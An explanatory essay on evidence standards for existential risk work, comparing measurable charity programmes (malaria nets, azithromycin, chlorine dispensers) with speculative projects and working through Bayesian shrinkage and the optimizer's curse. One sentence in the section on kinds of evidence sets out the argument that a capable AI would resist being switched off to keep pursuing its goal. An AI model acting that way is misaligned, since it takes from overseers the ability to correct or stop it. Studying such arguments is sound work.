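# How much evidence existential risk work needs before action, and whether long-term and near-term priorities then agree

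## What existential risk work is, and why its results are hard to observe

Existential risk work is the effort to prevent events that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. It includes technical research, such as how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems under control, and policy, such as rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. It also includes preparing for disasters that prevention fails to stop. Governments, universities and private donors pay for it.

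The results of existential risk work are unusually hard to observe, because no catastrophe happens when the work succeeds, and usually none happens when it fails either. People therefore disagree about the evidence bar, which is how strong the evidence for a project must be before someone acts on it by giving money, choosing a career or passing a law.

### Existential and global catastrophes

An existential catastrophe is an event that causes human extinction or permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom seems to have introduced the term "existential risk" in this sense in a 2002 paper, according to the forum post *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*. The philosopher Toby Ord divides existential catastrophes into extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out, in a typology that the Effective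 Altruism Forum's entry on *existential catastrophe* reproduces. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, writes that it is "not completely clear what this notion amounts to" and surveys several competing definitions.

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, whether or not humanity recovers. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley set the threshold at 5 billion deaths, more than any event in history has caused. Global and existential catastrophes overlap, but one can be much more likely than the other. Shulman and Thornley cite Ord's estimate of about 5% for a full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years. His estimate for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war in the same period is about 1 in 1,000, fifty times lower, because a catastrophe is not existential if civilisation recovers, even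 after many millennia.

How much that difference matters is a moral question. The podcast episode *David Thorstad evidence uncertainty and existential risk* includes a passage in which the philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the larger difference between peace and the first war, but he saw a much larger one between the two wars, because only the second also prevents future people from ever existing.

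### Whose benefit counts

Parfit's judgement points towards longtermism, which *Essays on Longtermism* (eds. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) describes as the view that improving the very long-run future is "a key moral priority of our time". Strong longtermism is the view that this is the most important moral aim.

The arithmetic behind strong longtermism shows why evidence is so contentious. Thornley's *Summary: The Case for Strong Longtermism* reports an example from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in which spending $1.2 billion to find the remaining large asteroids might cut the chance of extinction within a century by 1 in 300 billion. With an expected 10<sup>24</sup> future people, each $100 saves about 300,000 lives in expectation, compared with roughly 0.025 lives for the best projects that aim at the near term. Nobody could observe such a small change in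 risk, and the result depends almost entirely on the estimated size of the future population.

Neartermism is any view on doing good that does not give the far future this priority. A neartermist may still care a good deal about the next few generations. In a 2022 forum discussion, *Can we agree on a better name than 'near-termist'?*, David Reinstein objected both to the label and to the idea that everyone outside longtermism forms a natural group. The present-people view is narrower than neartermism because it counts only benefits to people alive now.

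A longtermist might pay for refuges in which a small population could survive a disaster and rebuild. Shulman and Thornley class these as "pure longtermist goods" because they do little for people alive today. A neartermist might pay for mosquito nets. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) records a grant of $276 million, approved in May 2026, for 92 million insecticide-treated nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, expects the nets to avert 67,000 deaths. Someone who holds the present-people view could favour the nets too. They could also favour prototype vaccines and better protective equipment against the next pandemic, if the risk to living people is high enough to justify the cost.

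### Kinds of evidence

The nets are a useful comparison because much about them can be measured. Three questions were central to GiveWell's decision: how well nets reduce malaria cases, how many children catch and die of malaria in each area, and how long the nets keep protecting people. None is easy to answer, but researchers can collect data on each.

The strongest evidence on questions of this kind usually comes from randomised trials. Researchers assign people or villages by lottery to receive the help or go without, so any later difference between the groups is due to the help or to chance. The next strongest comes from natural experiments, in which an accident divides people much as a lottery would. For example, if a shipment arrives late in one district, researchers can compare that district with a similar one next door.

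Both methods need many comparable cases, including some in which the bad outcome occurs. Humanity is a single case and has not gone extinct, so existential risk work has to rely on the weaker kinds of evidence.

A proxy measure is something people can observe and use in place of an outcome they care about but cannot observe. For example, the number of accidents at high-security laboratories could be a proxy for the risk of an engineered pandemic. A proxy is only as good as its link to the real outcome, and often nobody has tested that link.

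Researchers use models to calculate risks they cannot observe. They can extend the pattern of small disasters to large ones. For example, there are many small wars and few huge ones, and a curve fitted to the known sizes gives an estimate of how likely wars of sizes not yet seen are. Researchers can also multiply the probabilities of each step in a scenario. Ord reaches his figure of 10% for existential catastrophe from AI over a century by multiplying his own judgements of two probabilities, a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 and a 20% chance that it then ends in catastrophe.

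An expert forecast is judgement of that sort, from one person or many. Forecasts of rare events tend to span wide ranges. Shulman and Thornley cite Martin Hellman's estimate that the yearly risk of a war between the United States and Russia, starting from a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis, is between 0.02% and 0.5%, a 25-fold range. They also note a reason to be suspicious of surveys of machine learning researchers. In one earlier survey, small changes to the wording shifted the answers implausibly.

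The last kind of evidence is argument alone. One example is the argument that a capable AI system with almost any goal would have reason to resist being switched off, because it couldn't achieve that goal while off. Such an argument may be correct and may be the only warning available, but its premises can be wrong in ways nobody notices until there is something to observe.

This order is rough, since a careful model can deserve more trust than a botched trial, but it describes the field's position fairly well. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that they cannot base their estimates on past frequencies, and use near misses, statistical models and trends instead. The forum post *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticizes the same habit more strongly. It says the dominant approach relies on forecasts, toy models and thought experiments, and owes more to analytic philosophy than to empirical science.

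### Counterfactual impact and feedback loops

Funders need to know more than what happened after a project was funded. They also want to know its counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the project. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* counts only 46 million of the 92 million nets as counterfactual impact, because GiveWell thinks the other half would have reached people anyway.

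The calculation is harder for policy work. Sam Hilton, a former civil servant who helped run a British parliamentary group on future generations, distinguishes two percentages in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (2025), published under the username weeatquince. Attribution is an organisation's share of all the outside work behind a policy change, so the shares add up to 100%. The counterfactual figure is the likelihood that the change would not have happened without that organisation. Counterfactual figures can add up to far more than 100%. If ten organisations each took a step that the change needed, each would have a figure of 100%.

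Hilton gives his own group 50% for attribution and 67% for counterfactual impact on two changes: a new House of Lords committee on risk management, and a government promise to review how it assesses risk. These are honest guesses from firsthand experience, but nobody can check the 67% because nobody can observe what would have happened without the group.

A feedback loop is a way to observe whether an action is working soon enough to change course. A malaria programme can have one, since health workers can count cases after the nets arrive and the programme can respond. Hilton got his feedback about five years later, when he reassessed the policy changes and lowered his rating of their impact. He also complains that organisations often report meetings held or newspaper mentions as if they were impact. These counts are tempting because they are available quickly, but they measure activity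 rather than impact.

### A century in which nothing happens

It is hard to tell whether existential risk work succeeds by waiting to see if a catastrophe occurs. Suppose the risk of existential catastrophe is 0.2% a year, and a programme halves it to 0.1%. The starting figure is not outlandish, since Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a risk of global catastrophe of at least 17% over a hundred years, or a little under 0.2% a year.

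Without the programme, the chance of getting through one year is 0.998, and the chance of getting through a hundred years in a row is 0.998<sup>100</sup>, or about 82%. With the programme it is 0.999<sup>100</sup>, about 90%. Divide the second by the first:

0.999<sup>100</sup> ÷ 0.998<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.905 ÷ 0.819 ≈ 1.1

A century without catastrophe is only about 1.1 times as likely if the programme works as it is if the programme does nothing. Someone who initially considers these two possibilities equally likely should be about 52.5% confident that the programme works after such a century, and 50.25% confident after only ten years. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 that it works would take roughly 3,000 years without catastrophe.

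Yet by assumption the programme cut the risk of an existential catastrophe within the century by more than eight percentage points. This benefit is enormous, but it left almost no trace in the record.

A thousand towns that each face an independent 0.2% yearly chance of a serious flood would suffer about 200 floods over a century. A thousand similar towns with defences that halve the risk would suffer about 100. The benefit is easy to see across a thousand towns, but hard to see in a single town with the same risk and the same defences. The results of existential risk work are hard to observe for the same reason, because there is only one world.

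An actual catastrophe would be somewhat more informative, unless it caused extinction and left nobody to learn from it. A catastrophe is about 1.9 times as likely over the century if the programme has no effect as it is if the programme works, so its occurrence would be evidence against the programme.

This difficulty applies only to observing the final outcome. Laboratory leaks and false alarms of missile attack happen more often than catastrophes do, so researchers could detect much sooner whether a programme had halved them. Counting fewer false alarms as progress against war, however, assumes that halving them reduces the risk of war by a comparable amount. That assumption may well be right, but the drop in false alarms would not confirm it.

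### Four levels of demand

A debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, produced a simple way to sort the possible reactions. The debate took place under *Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism*, which Hilton posted as weeatquince on 30 December 2021 and labelled "vague musings". The post gives ten arguments, which he calls weak, that it would not be very surprising if longtermists and neartermists ended up with the same priorities.

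In the sixth argument, which is about feedback, Hilton argues that most people who try to do good fail but remain convinced that they are succeeding. Without short feedback loops, it may be best to assume that one is not achieving much. A commenter worried that this would rule out work on existential catastrophes, because the only real test is whether fewer of them occur, and no further tests are possible after the first catastrophe. The reply described the need for evidence as a spectrum with four levels.

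| Evidence demanded | Existential risk work that passes |
|---|---|
| Very strong | Probably none |
| Medium | Mainly policy change and technical safety research, where the work is also useful at once in ordinary settings |
| Weak | Most current work, except some speculative research without clear goals and some projects that donors must take on trust |
| None | All of it |

The reply's examples at the medium level are better prediction and vaccine technology. Forecasters can score a new method against next year's events, and doctors can use a new kind of vaccine on an ordinary disease, so both kinds of work get feedback. But that feedback doesn't measure any change in the risk of extinction. Accepting a project at this level therefore means assuming that success on everyday problems is a fair proxy for success in reducing that risk.

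The reply's example of a project taken on trust is AI research that an organisation keeps private, so donors cannot inspect what they paid for. The reply also concedes that a single bar for evidence is a simplification. In practice, people weigh the quality of the evidence against the scale of the problem and the cost of the work, and a funder may accept weaker evidence when more is at stake.

The ladder comes with a claim about convergence, or agreement between longtermist and neartermist priorities. The two sides can converge on problems (both worry about pandemics), on projects (both would fund the same vaccine) or on how much to spend. The claim is mainly about projects: the higher the evidence bar, the more likely the two sides are to choose the same ones. Agreement is more likely at the medium level than at the weak one and, according to the reply, almost certain at the very top, because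 both sides would be left mostly with work that randomised trials or similarly strong evidence can justify.

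## The view that action should wait for measured results

On the strictest view, a project should show measured results before it gets substantial funding. People who hold this view start from Hilton's point that most people who try to do good fail without noticing. They argue that if this happens in clinics and schools, where anyone can check the results, it should happen at least as often in work whose results nobody can see.

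### Why good intentions are weak evidence

The forum essay *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* makes the argument from feedback against speculative work on existential risk. Its author thinks existential risk is important and would keep funding well-supported ways to reduce it.

The essay compares funding projects without feedback to picking shares. An investor may have good reasons to expect Indian shares to outperform shares elsewhere, but beating the market is very hard, and the investor would probably do better with a broad mix of assets. A donor considering a project without feedback should likewise ask how such projects usually turn out, as well as how good this one looks.

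Feedback also lets a programme improve, because funders can drop what fails and expand what works. These gains compound. If a programme's staff learn enough each year to do 10% more good per dollar, then after ten years they do about 2.6 times as much good per dollar as when they began. A project whose staff cannot learn would have to start out about 2.6 times as effective to match them by then.

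The essay gives no figure for how often programmes fail, but one of the better-known counts comes from American education. In 2013 the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, a Washington non-profit, looked at 90 programmes and practices that the US Institute of Education Sciences had put through randomised trials since 2002. About nine in ten had weak effects or none, although each had seemed promising enough to justify an expensive trial.

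Microfinance, or small loans to poor people, is a similar case. Muhammad Yunus and the Grameen Bank shared the Nobel Peace Prize for it in 2006, but trials of programmes from that decade found only small average effects on profits and income, according to GiveWell's *How We’re Searching for the Best Ways to Help in 2026* (2026). Some newer versions look more promising.

These results are a good reason to distrust enthusiasm. But they don't show how often existential risk work fails, because a reading scheme and a rule about dangerous pathogens have little in common. A trial can also miss a real effect if the effect is small or if the comparison group gets something nearly as good.

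### From a trial to a cost per life

GiveWell is the best-known funder that works close to this standard. It calculates a cost per life saved from the result of a trial. GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* lists the inputs for one programme, which provides preventive malaria medicine to young children in Nigeria during the rainy months.

A monthly course costs $1.37 and each child gets 4.4 courses on average, so a season of treatment costs about $6 per child. Around 70% of malaria deaths fall in that season, and GiveWell expects the medicine to cut deaths by 46%. If the cut applies to the season's deaths, the medicine prevents about 32% of the year's malaria deaths (0.70 × 0.46).

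GiveWell estimates that the programme saves a life for about $3,000, which is enough to treat roughly 500 children. Leaving aside its other adjustments, such as whether another donor would have paid anyway, this estimate holds only if about 1 in 160 of those children would die of malaria each year without the medicine. The trials provide evidence only for the 46%, and the other inputs come from accounts, health statistics and judgement.

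GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) puts the average cost of saving a life through its four top charities at between $3,500, for vitamin A supplements, and $5,500, for mosquito nets. These averages cover funding from 2022 to 2024.

GiveWell (2026) compares health programmes with others, such as those that raise incomes, by using as a benchmark the good done by giving cash to people who live on $2.15 a day. The benchmark counts only the increase in what they consume. GiveWell defines one unit of value as doubling such a person's consumption, and estimates the benchmark at about 0.003 units per dollar. In 2026 it lowered its funding bar from 8 times the benchmark to 6 times, or from about 0.024 units per dollar to 0.018.

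That bar sets how much good a dollar must do, not how strong the evidence must be. GiveWell lowered it because it expected to have more money to give away, and in *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) it estimates that the change may allow about $90 million in extra grants during the year. Most of the money goes to grants well above the bar. In 2025, when the bar was 8 times the benchmark, GiveWell's grants averaged about 16 times.

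GiveWell also calls its cost-effectiveness figures "extremely rough" and relies on other factors, such as an organisation's track record, when two estimates are close. So even GiveWell doesn't wait for proof, but it does have estimates that later measurements can correct, which most existential risk work lacks.

### Whether a result carries over to new places

A good trial shows how a programme affected its participants, but funders want to know how it will affect other people. In *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?* (2020), the economist Eva Vivalt collected results from more than 600 studies of 20 kinds of development programme and found that the effects of the same kind of programme varied widely between studies. Government-run programmes also had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, so a successful pilot may have less effect if a government takes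 it over.

GiveWell tries to allow for this. Its *Helen Keller Intl — Vitamin A Supplementation (December 2024)* assumes that the supplements cut child mortality by about 3% in some places and 11% in others. Helen Keller Intl's *GiveWell Podcast Spotlights ‘Evidence-Backed, Cost-Effective, and Scalable’ Vitamin A Supplementation* acknowledges that many of the trials are decades old and that newer data suggest a smaller effect. GiveWell still rates its latest grant for the supplements at 25 times the benchmark.

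The antibiotic azithromycin shows how easily a good trial result can fail to support the programme it is meant to justify. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Azithromycin to Reduce Child Mortality* (2019) reviews the main trial, MORDOR. Researchers randomly assigned 1,533 communities in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania to azithromycin or a placebo, and treated children aged 1 to 59 months twice a year for two years. The trial began with about 190,000 children. Deaths were 13.5% lower in the azithromycin communities.

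Most of that fall came from Niger, where deaths fell by 18%. The falls in Malawi and Tanzania were about 6% and 3%, and either could easily have been chance. GiveWell judged the trial high quality and thought the programme might be good enough to fund, but worried about relying so heavily on one trial.

In 2020 the World Health Organization suggested that countries with high child mortality consider the treatment only for infants aged 1 to 11 months. This was a reasonable guess, because the youngest babies had shown the largest fall in deaths and treating fewer children should breed fewer resistant bacteria, but nobody had tested treating only infants.

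Researchers have since done so. *Mass Azithromycin Provision for Infants in Mali and Survival* (Haidara, Adubra and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which about 149,000 infants received azithromycin or a placebo. *Integration of azithromycin mass administration to 1–11-month-old children* (Yago-Wienne, Toure and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial of about 300,000 infants in Burkina Faso. The last column of the table gives the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data.

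| Where | Ages treated | Doses a year | Deaths compared with placebo | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi, Niger, Tanzania | 1–59 months | 2 | 13.5% lower | 7% to 20% lower |
| Mali | 1–11 months | 2 | No difference | 17% lower to 19% higher |
| Mali | 1–11 months | 4 | 7% lower | 25% lower to 15% higher |
| Burkina Faso | 1–11 months | 2 | 4% higher | 25% lower to 46% higher |

A third trial compared the two approaches directly in 3,000 communities in Niger. *Seasonality of underweight among infants 1–11 months old in Niger* describes its three groups, which received azithromycin for all children under five, azithromycin for infants only, or placebo. Haidara and colleagues report that treating all the children reduced deaths, but treating only infants did not reduce them significantly. Infants seem to have benefited from the treatment of older children around them, perhaps because fewer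 infections were spreading.

In July 2026 *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), by the large grantmaker Coefficient Giving, listed a $6.3 million grant, made on GiveWell's recommendation, to give azithromycin to infants in Burkina Faso. Coefficient Giving justified the grant by citing a fall in deaths of roughly 14% in a large trial, but that figure comes from treating children up to the age of five. Six months earlier, Yago-Wienne and colleagues had published a trial that found no benefit from treating infants alone, in the same country and through the same kind of health campaign. Helen Keller, the charity receiving the grant, had helped run that trial.

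GiveWell may have reasons that Coefficient Giving's short description leaves out, and each infant trial alone is too imprecise to rule out a 14% fall. Pooling the two sets of twice-yearly results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an estimate of almost no effect, with a range from about 14% lower to 18% higher. On this evidence, 14% is the wrong number to expect from a programme limited to infants, an error nobody could have spotted without the trials.

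### When the monitoring is wrong

Chlorine dispensers are the clearest recent case of feedback overturning a belief. The charity Evidence Action installs them beside wells and springs in rural Africa so people can add chlorine to their water as they collect it. In January 2022 GiveWell recommended a grant of about $65 million for the programme in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi. GiveWell's *Lookback* reports that about 53,000 dispensers were in place by the end of 2023, against a forecast of 51,000.

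The charity's staff regularly tested household water for chlorine, and their results looked good. Then a separate study in Kenya, which GiveWell also funded, found much lower chlorine use in some of the same areas. The figures were hard to compare, partly because of the pandemic, but the gap was large enough to worry both organisations. In 2025 GiveWell paid about $926,000 for independent surveys in Uganda and Malawi, as GiveWell's *Development Innovation Lab and Innovations for Poverty Action — Chlorine Coverage Surveys* records.

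According to GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 25*, the surveys implied that roughly 2 million people were using the dispensers, not the 5 million GiveWell had thought. Evidence Action's *Following the evidence, even when it's hard* puts the shortfall at about 70%.

No single error explains the gap. Local volunteers who promoted the dispensers also supplied the lists of households to visit, and the samples leaned towards known users. Staff read the chlorine level by matching a water sample to a colour wheel, so their hopes could have affected the reading. Modest errors like these multiply, so four that each inflate the result by a third would together make it about three times too high.

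To check the data, the charity had supervisors telephone 5% to 10% of the households and analysts look for odd patterns in locations and times. Those checks can detect an interview that never happened, but they cannot correct a list that leaves out people who stopped using chlorine.

With the new figures, the cost of preventing the loss of one year of healthy life in Malawi was $1,061, above the charity's own limit of $690. The charity is closing its dispensers there and keeping those in the parts of Uganda where the cost is $618. GiveWell did not renew its support in either country. It now includes outside surveys in its water grants and thinks it should have paid for them earlier.

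This supports the strict view's main point, because capable people who wanted the truth were wrong about their own programme by a factor of about three. But the programme had already met a high standard of evidence, with trials supporting the chlorine and regular monitoring of its use. Correcting the error took more than three years from the grant and depended on people outside the charity. Independent measurement cost only about 1.4% of the grant.

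GiveWell now reviews some of its past grants, and its *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) discusses four of these reviews, including one of the dispensers. Another covers a $17 million grant from 2020 to New Incentives, which pays small sums to parents in northern Nigeria who bring their babies for vaccination. GiveWell had expected the grant to prevent about 4,000 deaths and now thinks it prevented about 8,000, mainly because the cost per child was half the $40 it had assumed. The new figure is still an estimate, based on better cost and enrolment data and the results of an older trial rather than a count of deaths.

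GiveWell checked whether a 2023 grant for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo reduced deaths. Net campaigns reached different provinces at different times, so its researchers could compare children born just before a campaign with those born just after. The result was close to the 25% fall in child mortality they had predicted.

The fourth review was less conclusive. Results for Development, a non-profit, had helped the Tanzanian government keep clinics stocked with amoxicillin, an antibiotic used to treat pneumonia. The share of clinics with the drug rose from about 50% in 2017 to about 90% in 2022, but the government had wanted to raise it anyway. GiveWell's researchers used medicines outside the programme as a rough guide to what would have happened without it, and found that supplies of those had risen too, though more slowly. One of the researchers, Adam Salisbury,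 also interviewed officials, who described how the non-profit had improved their forecasts of demand. He said he would support such a grant again.

### What a bar on measurement leaves out

The main objection to the strict standard is that it will favour measurable effects over important ones. GiveWell partly concedes this by remaining interested in grants like the Tanzanian one, which falls well short of the standard. Tanzanian officials told GiveWell that one of the grant's main benefits had been better forecasting for mosquito nets and HIV drugs, which nobody had planned to measure because nobody had expected it.

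Cash transfers are another example. After new research, GiveWell now considers GiveDirectly's main cash programme three to four times as cost-effective as it did before, so a donor who relied on the earlier estimate would have undervalued it. One of GiveWell's research teams is now accepting more uncertainty to reduce the chance of missing very good programmes in areas it hasn't funded before.

The objection is stronger for existential risk. In a century without a catastrophe, a useless programme and an enormously valuable one would both fail a test that requires a measured fall in catastrophes, so a funder couldn't use the test to tell them apart. Infant azithromycin is different because researchers looked for an effect with a method that could have found one.

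A high failure rate is also not enough reason to wait for measured results. Suppose nine out of ten untested projects achieve nothing, and the tenth does 50 times as much good per dollar as the best tested programme. A donor who spreads money evenly over all ten would still do five times as much good, on average, as one who funds the tested programme. But nobody has measured the 50, and much of the disagreement is about how far to believe such a number.

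Holders of the strict view can rightly reply that unmeasured work can do harm without anyone finding out. If three of the nine failures in the example each did 20 units of harm, the ten projects together would produce 50 units of good and 60 of harm, and the donor would have done better to keep the money. Such harm is plausible. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* mentions that technology for deflecting asteroids might also let someone aim one at an enemy.

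But programmes with measured results can also have hidden harms. Children in the communities given azithromycin carried more bacteria resistant to that family of antibiotics, and in 2019 GiveWell had not tried to calculate how many deaths this might eventually cause. A two-year trial of child mortality could not answer that question. The same worry applies to any project with slow side effects, however good its trials are.

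The strict view works best when a measurement is on the way or someone could fund one. It made sense to test azithromycin on infants before treating millions of them, and it would have made sense to survey the chlorine users sooner. If the final outcome will never be measured, waiting for a measurement means rejecting the project permanently, and a poor record among school programmes is not enough to justify that.

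The view that action should wait for measured results justifies asking how the people running an unmeasured project would find out if they were making things worse. Some projects have a decent answer. A team trying to make laboratories safer, for example, can track accidents, preferably with someone outside the team counting them.

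## The view that weak evidence should be discounted, not excluded

A donor willing to fund projects without measured results still has to decide how much to trust estimates of their benefits. On one view, a project needs no minimum level of evidence to compete for money, but the weaker its evidence, the more the donor discounts its estimated benefit. A speculative project gets funded if its discounted estimate is still large enough.

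People usually calculate the discount by shrinkage, which means moving an uncertain estimate towards what they expected beforehand. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued for this method in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He was replying to donors who multiplied a few guesses together and treated the result as the amount of good their money would do.

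### Averaging an estimate with a prior expectation

Karnofsky compares a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older restaurant's score more. BeerAdvocate adjusted for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average score of 3.66. The same rule would give the new restaurant a score of 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

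Using ten imaginary reviews is a judgement call. Karnofsky believed that the site had once added more, and that when it reduced the number, lesser-known beers overtook mainstream ones at the top of the list.

Charities have no reviews to count, so Karnofsky measures the strength of the evidence by how large the error in an estimate is likely to be. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, did the mathematics for him.

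Suppose that before seeing any estimate, a donor's beliefs about a project's true value *v* form a bell curve, or normal distribution, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. This curve is the donor's prior. The estimate *x* is the true value plus an error, and the errors form a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation *e*. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible *v* is then proportional to its prior probability times the chance of getting the estimate *x* if *v* is the true value:

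exp[−(*v* − *m*)² ÷ 2*s*²] × exp[−(*x* − *v*)² ÷ 2*e*²]

The product is another bell curve. Its mean is at its peak, where the slope is zero:

(*v* − *m*) ÷ *s*² = (*x* − *v*) ÷ *e*²

Solving for *v* gives the donor's new expectation:

*v* = (*m* ÷ *s*² + *x* ÷ *e*²) ÷ (1 ÷ *s*² + 1 ÷ *e*²)

The updated estimate is an average of the prior mean and the new estimate, each weighted by its precision, or one divided by the variance (the standard deviation squared). If the new estimate's error is as large as the spread of the prior, the updated estimate lies halfway between the two. If the error is three times as large, the new estimate gets a tenth of the weight. With a standard deviation of *s* for the prior and *e* for the error, the updated distribution has a variance of 1 ÷ (1 ÷ *s*² + 1 ÷ *e*²), so it is narrower than the prior.

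### A tested project against a speculative one

Estimates of good done per dollar often differ by factors of ten, so the formula is easier to apply to their base-10 logarithms. If the typical project is 1x, it scores 0 on this scale, a 10x project scores 1 and a 1,000x project scores 3. A trial might put a tested project at 10x with a standard error of 0.3, which is a factor of two either way. A chain of guesses might put a speculative project at 1,000x with a standard error of 1.5, which is a factor of about 32 either way.

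Suppose first that the prior has a spread of 0.5, so that about two-thirds of projects do between a third and three times as much good as the typical one. The prior's precision is then 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4. The tested estimate has a precision of 1 ÷ 0.09 = 11.1, so its logarithm falls from 1 to 11.1 ÷ 15.1 = 0.735, which corresponds to 5.4x. The speculative estimate has a precision of only 0.44, so its logarithm falls from 3 to 3 × 0.44 ÷ 4.44 = 0.3, which corresponds to 2.0x. The speculative estimate was a hundred times the tested one before this adjustment and is less than half of it afterward.

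With a spread of 1, about two-thirds of projects lie between a tenth and ten times the typical one, and the result changes.

| Spread of the prior | Tested, median | Speculative, median | Tested, mean | Speculative, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.4x | 2.0x | 6.5x | 3.6x |
| 1 | 8.3x | 8.4x | 10x | 52x |

The median is the value the project is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. The mean is higher because a bell curve in logarithms has a long upper tail in ordinary numbers. It equals the median multiplied by exp(2.65 × the new variance). The speculative project overtakes the tested one when the spread reaches about 1 if donors compare medians, or about 0.66 if they compare means. Two donors who accept the same two estimates, with the same errors, could therefore fund different projects.

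A donor who wants to do the most expected good should use the mean. But about 60% of the speculative project's mean of 52x comes from a 1-in-20 chance that it is better than about 200x, the part of the curve that is hardest to check. The wide prior is also a bold assumption. With a spread of 1, a project chosen without any evidence has a mean value of about 14x, which is higher than the tested project's.

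Logarithms also leave out projects that do nothing or do harm, because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. Toby Ord raised this in the comments under Karnofsky's post, noting that some health programmes do harm overall. An even chance that the speculative project does nothing would cut its mean to 26x, which is still ahead, but a 10% chance that it does 500x worth of harm would cancel the whole benefit.

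### The optimizer's curse

Comparing many projects creates another reason to discount the estimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that whoever picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. The highest estimate is likely to be one that was too high.

Suppose three projects are all worth zero and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 too high on average. With 30 projects it will be about 2 too high, according to a textbook passage that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes. The overestimate shrinks as the true values move apart, but more slowly than the paper first reported. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) raised the average overestimate for true values one standard deviation apart from 0.22,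 the result of a faulty simulation, to 0.54.

Choosing the option with the highest estimate may still be right. As the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the mistake is to expect that option to do as well as estimated. If all the estimates are equally reliable, shrinkage lowers them without changing their order.

The order does change when some estimates are much less reliable than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated 30 projects whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. Half were grounded projects, whose estimates had an error of 50 lives, and half were speculative, with an error of 200. Picking the highest estimate meant picking a speculative project 93% of the time, and that choice was usually wrong. Always picking the grounded project with the highest estimate saved nearly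 twice as many lives. Shrinkage multiplies the grounded estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2. With that correction, the choice between the two kinds was right about 75% of the time.

But titotal gave both kinds of project the same spread of true effects. If the true effects of the speculative projects had varied four times as much as those of the grounded ones, the same weight of 0.8 would have been right for their estimates. So the discount depends on how large the errors are compared with the real differences between projects.

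A funder can sometimes work out from experience how much to discount an estimate. If errors are independent of true values, the variance of the estimates is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors. A funder who knows how far past estimates missed can therefore subtract the variance of the errors to find how much the true values vary. GiveWell can learn from some past errors, such as its count of chlorine users. It also sets discounts by judgement. According to titotal, it multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming by 0.13 because the evidence comes mostly from follow-ups to one experiment. Funders of existential risk work see the estimates but never the true values, so they can't easily tell whether an estimate of 1,000x reflects an unusually good project or an unusually large error.

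titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, extended the argument to lists of threats. In this simulation a researcher estimates the danger of 100 threats, typically with errors of up to a factor of 100 either way, and picks the worst. The median overestimate of the chosen threat is about 60,000-fold.

That number comes largely from the inputs. titotal assumes that true probabilities start at 1 in 10 million and that threats ten times as dangerous are ten times as rare. The chance that any of the 100 threats has a true probability above 1% is then about 1 in 1,000, so an estimate above 1% is almost certainly a mistake before anyone has looked at the arguments for it. One commenter, dan.pandori, objected that the true threats differ too little in this model and the estimates err too much. titotal tried milder settings and still found a median overestimate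 of more than 100-fold.

The simulation gives good reason to distrust the highest-ranked items in any list of guesses. It is much weaker evidence about AI or pandemics in particular, because it contains no information about either. titotal still favours protecting people against these threats, since a disaster can be well worth preventing even if it is unlikely to end humanity.

### When more evidence is worth buying

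A donor can reduce the discount by paying for better evidence. The value of that evidence is how much it improves the donor's choice on average. Another commenter on titotal's post, Jack_S, pointed out that this value can be very high for a project that looks excellent on doubtful evidence.

Suppose a donor has $10 million. A tested project does 10 units of good per million dollars. A speculative one has a 10% chance of doing 80 units per million and otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is 8 units per million. Without more evidence, the donor should fund the tested project and get 100 units.

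Now suppose a $1 million study would show whether the speculative project works. The donor then has $9 million left to spend. If the project works, which has a 10% chance, the donor funds it and gets 720 units. Otherwise the donor funds the tested project and gets 90. The average is 72 + 81 = 153 units, and the study would be worth buying at any price up to about $4.1 million.

Real studies are sometimes wrong. If this one had an 80% chance of a positive result when the project worked and a 10% chance when it didn't, the average would fall to 132 units, which is still better than not doing the study.

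But a study has no use if no result could change the decision. In the earlier example, a century without catastrophe was only 1.1 times as likely if the programme worked as if it did nothing. Evidence that weak would raise the speculative project's chance of working from 10% to 10.9% and its average to 8.7 units, and the donor would still fund the tested project. Money for research on existential risk projects is therefore better spent testing steps that can visibly fail, such as using a new air filter to stop a virus.

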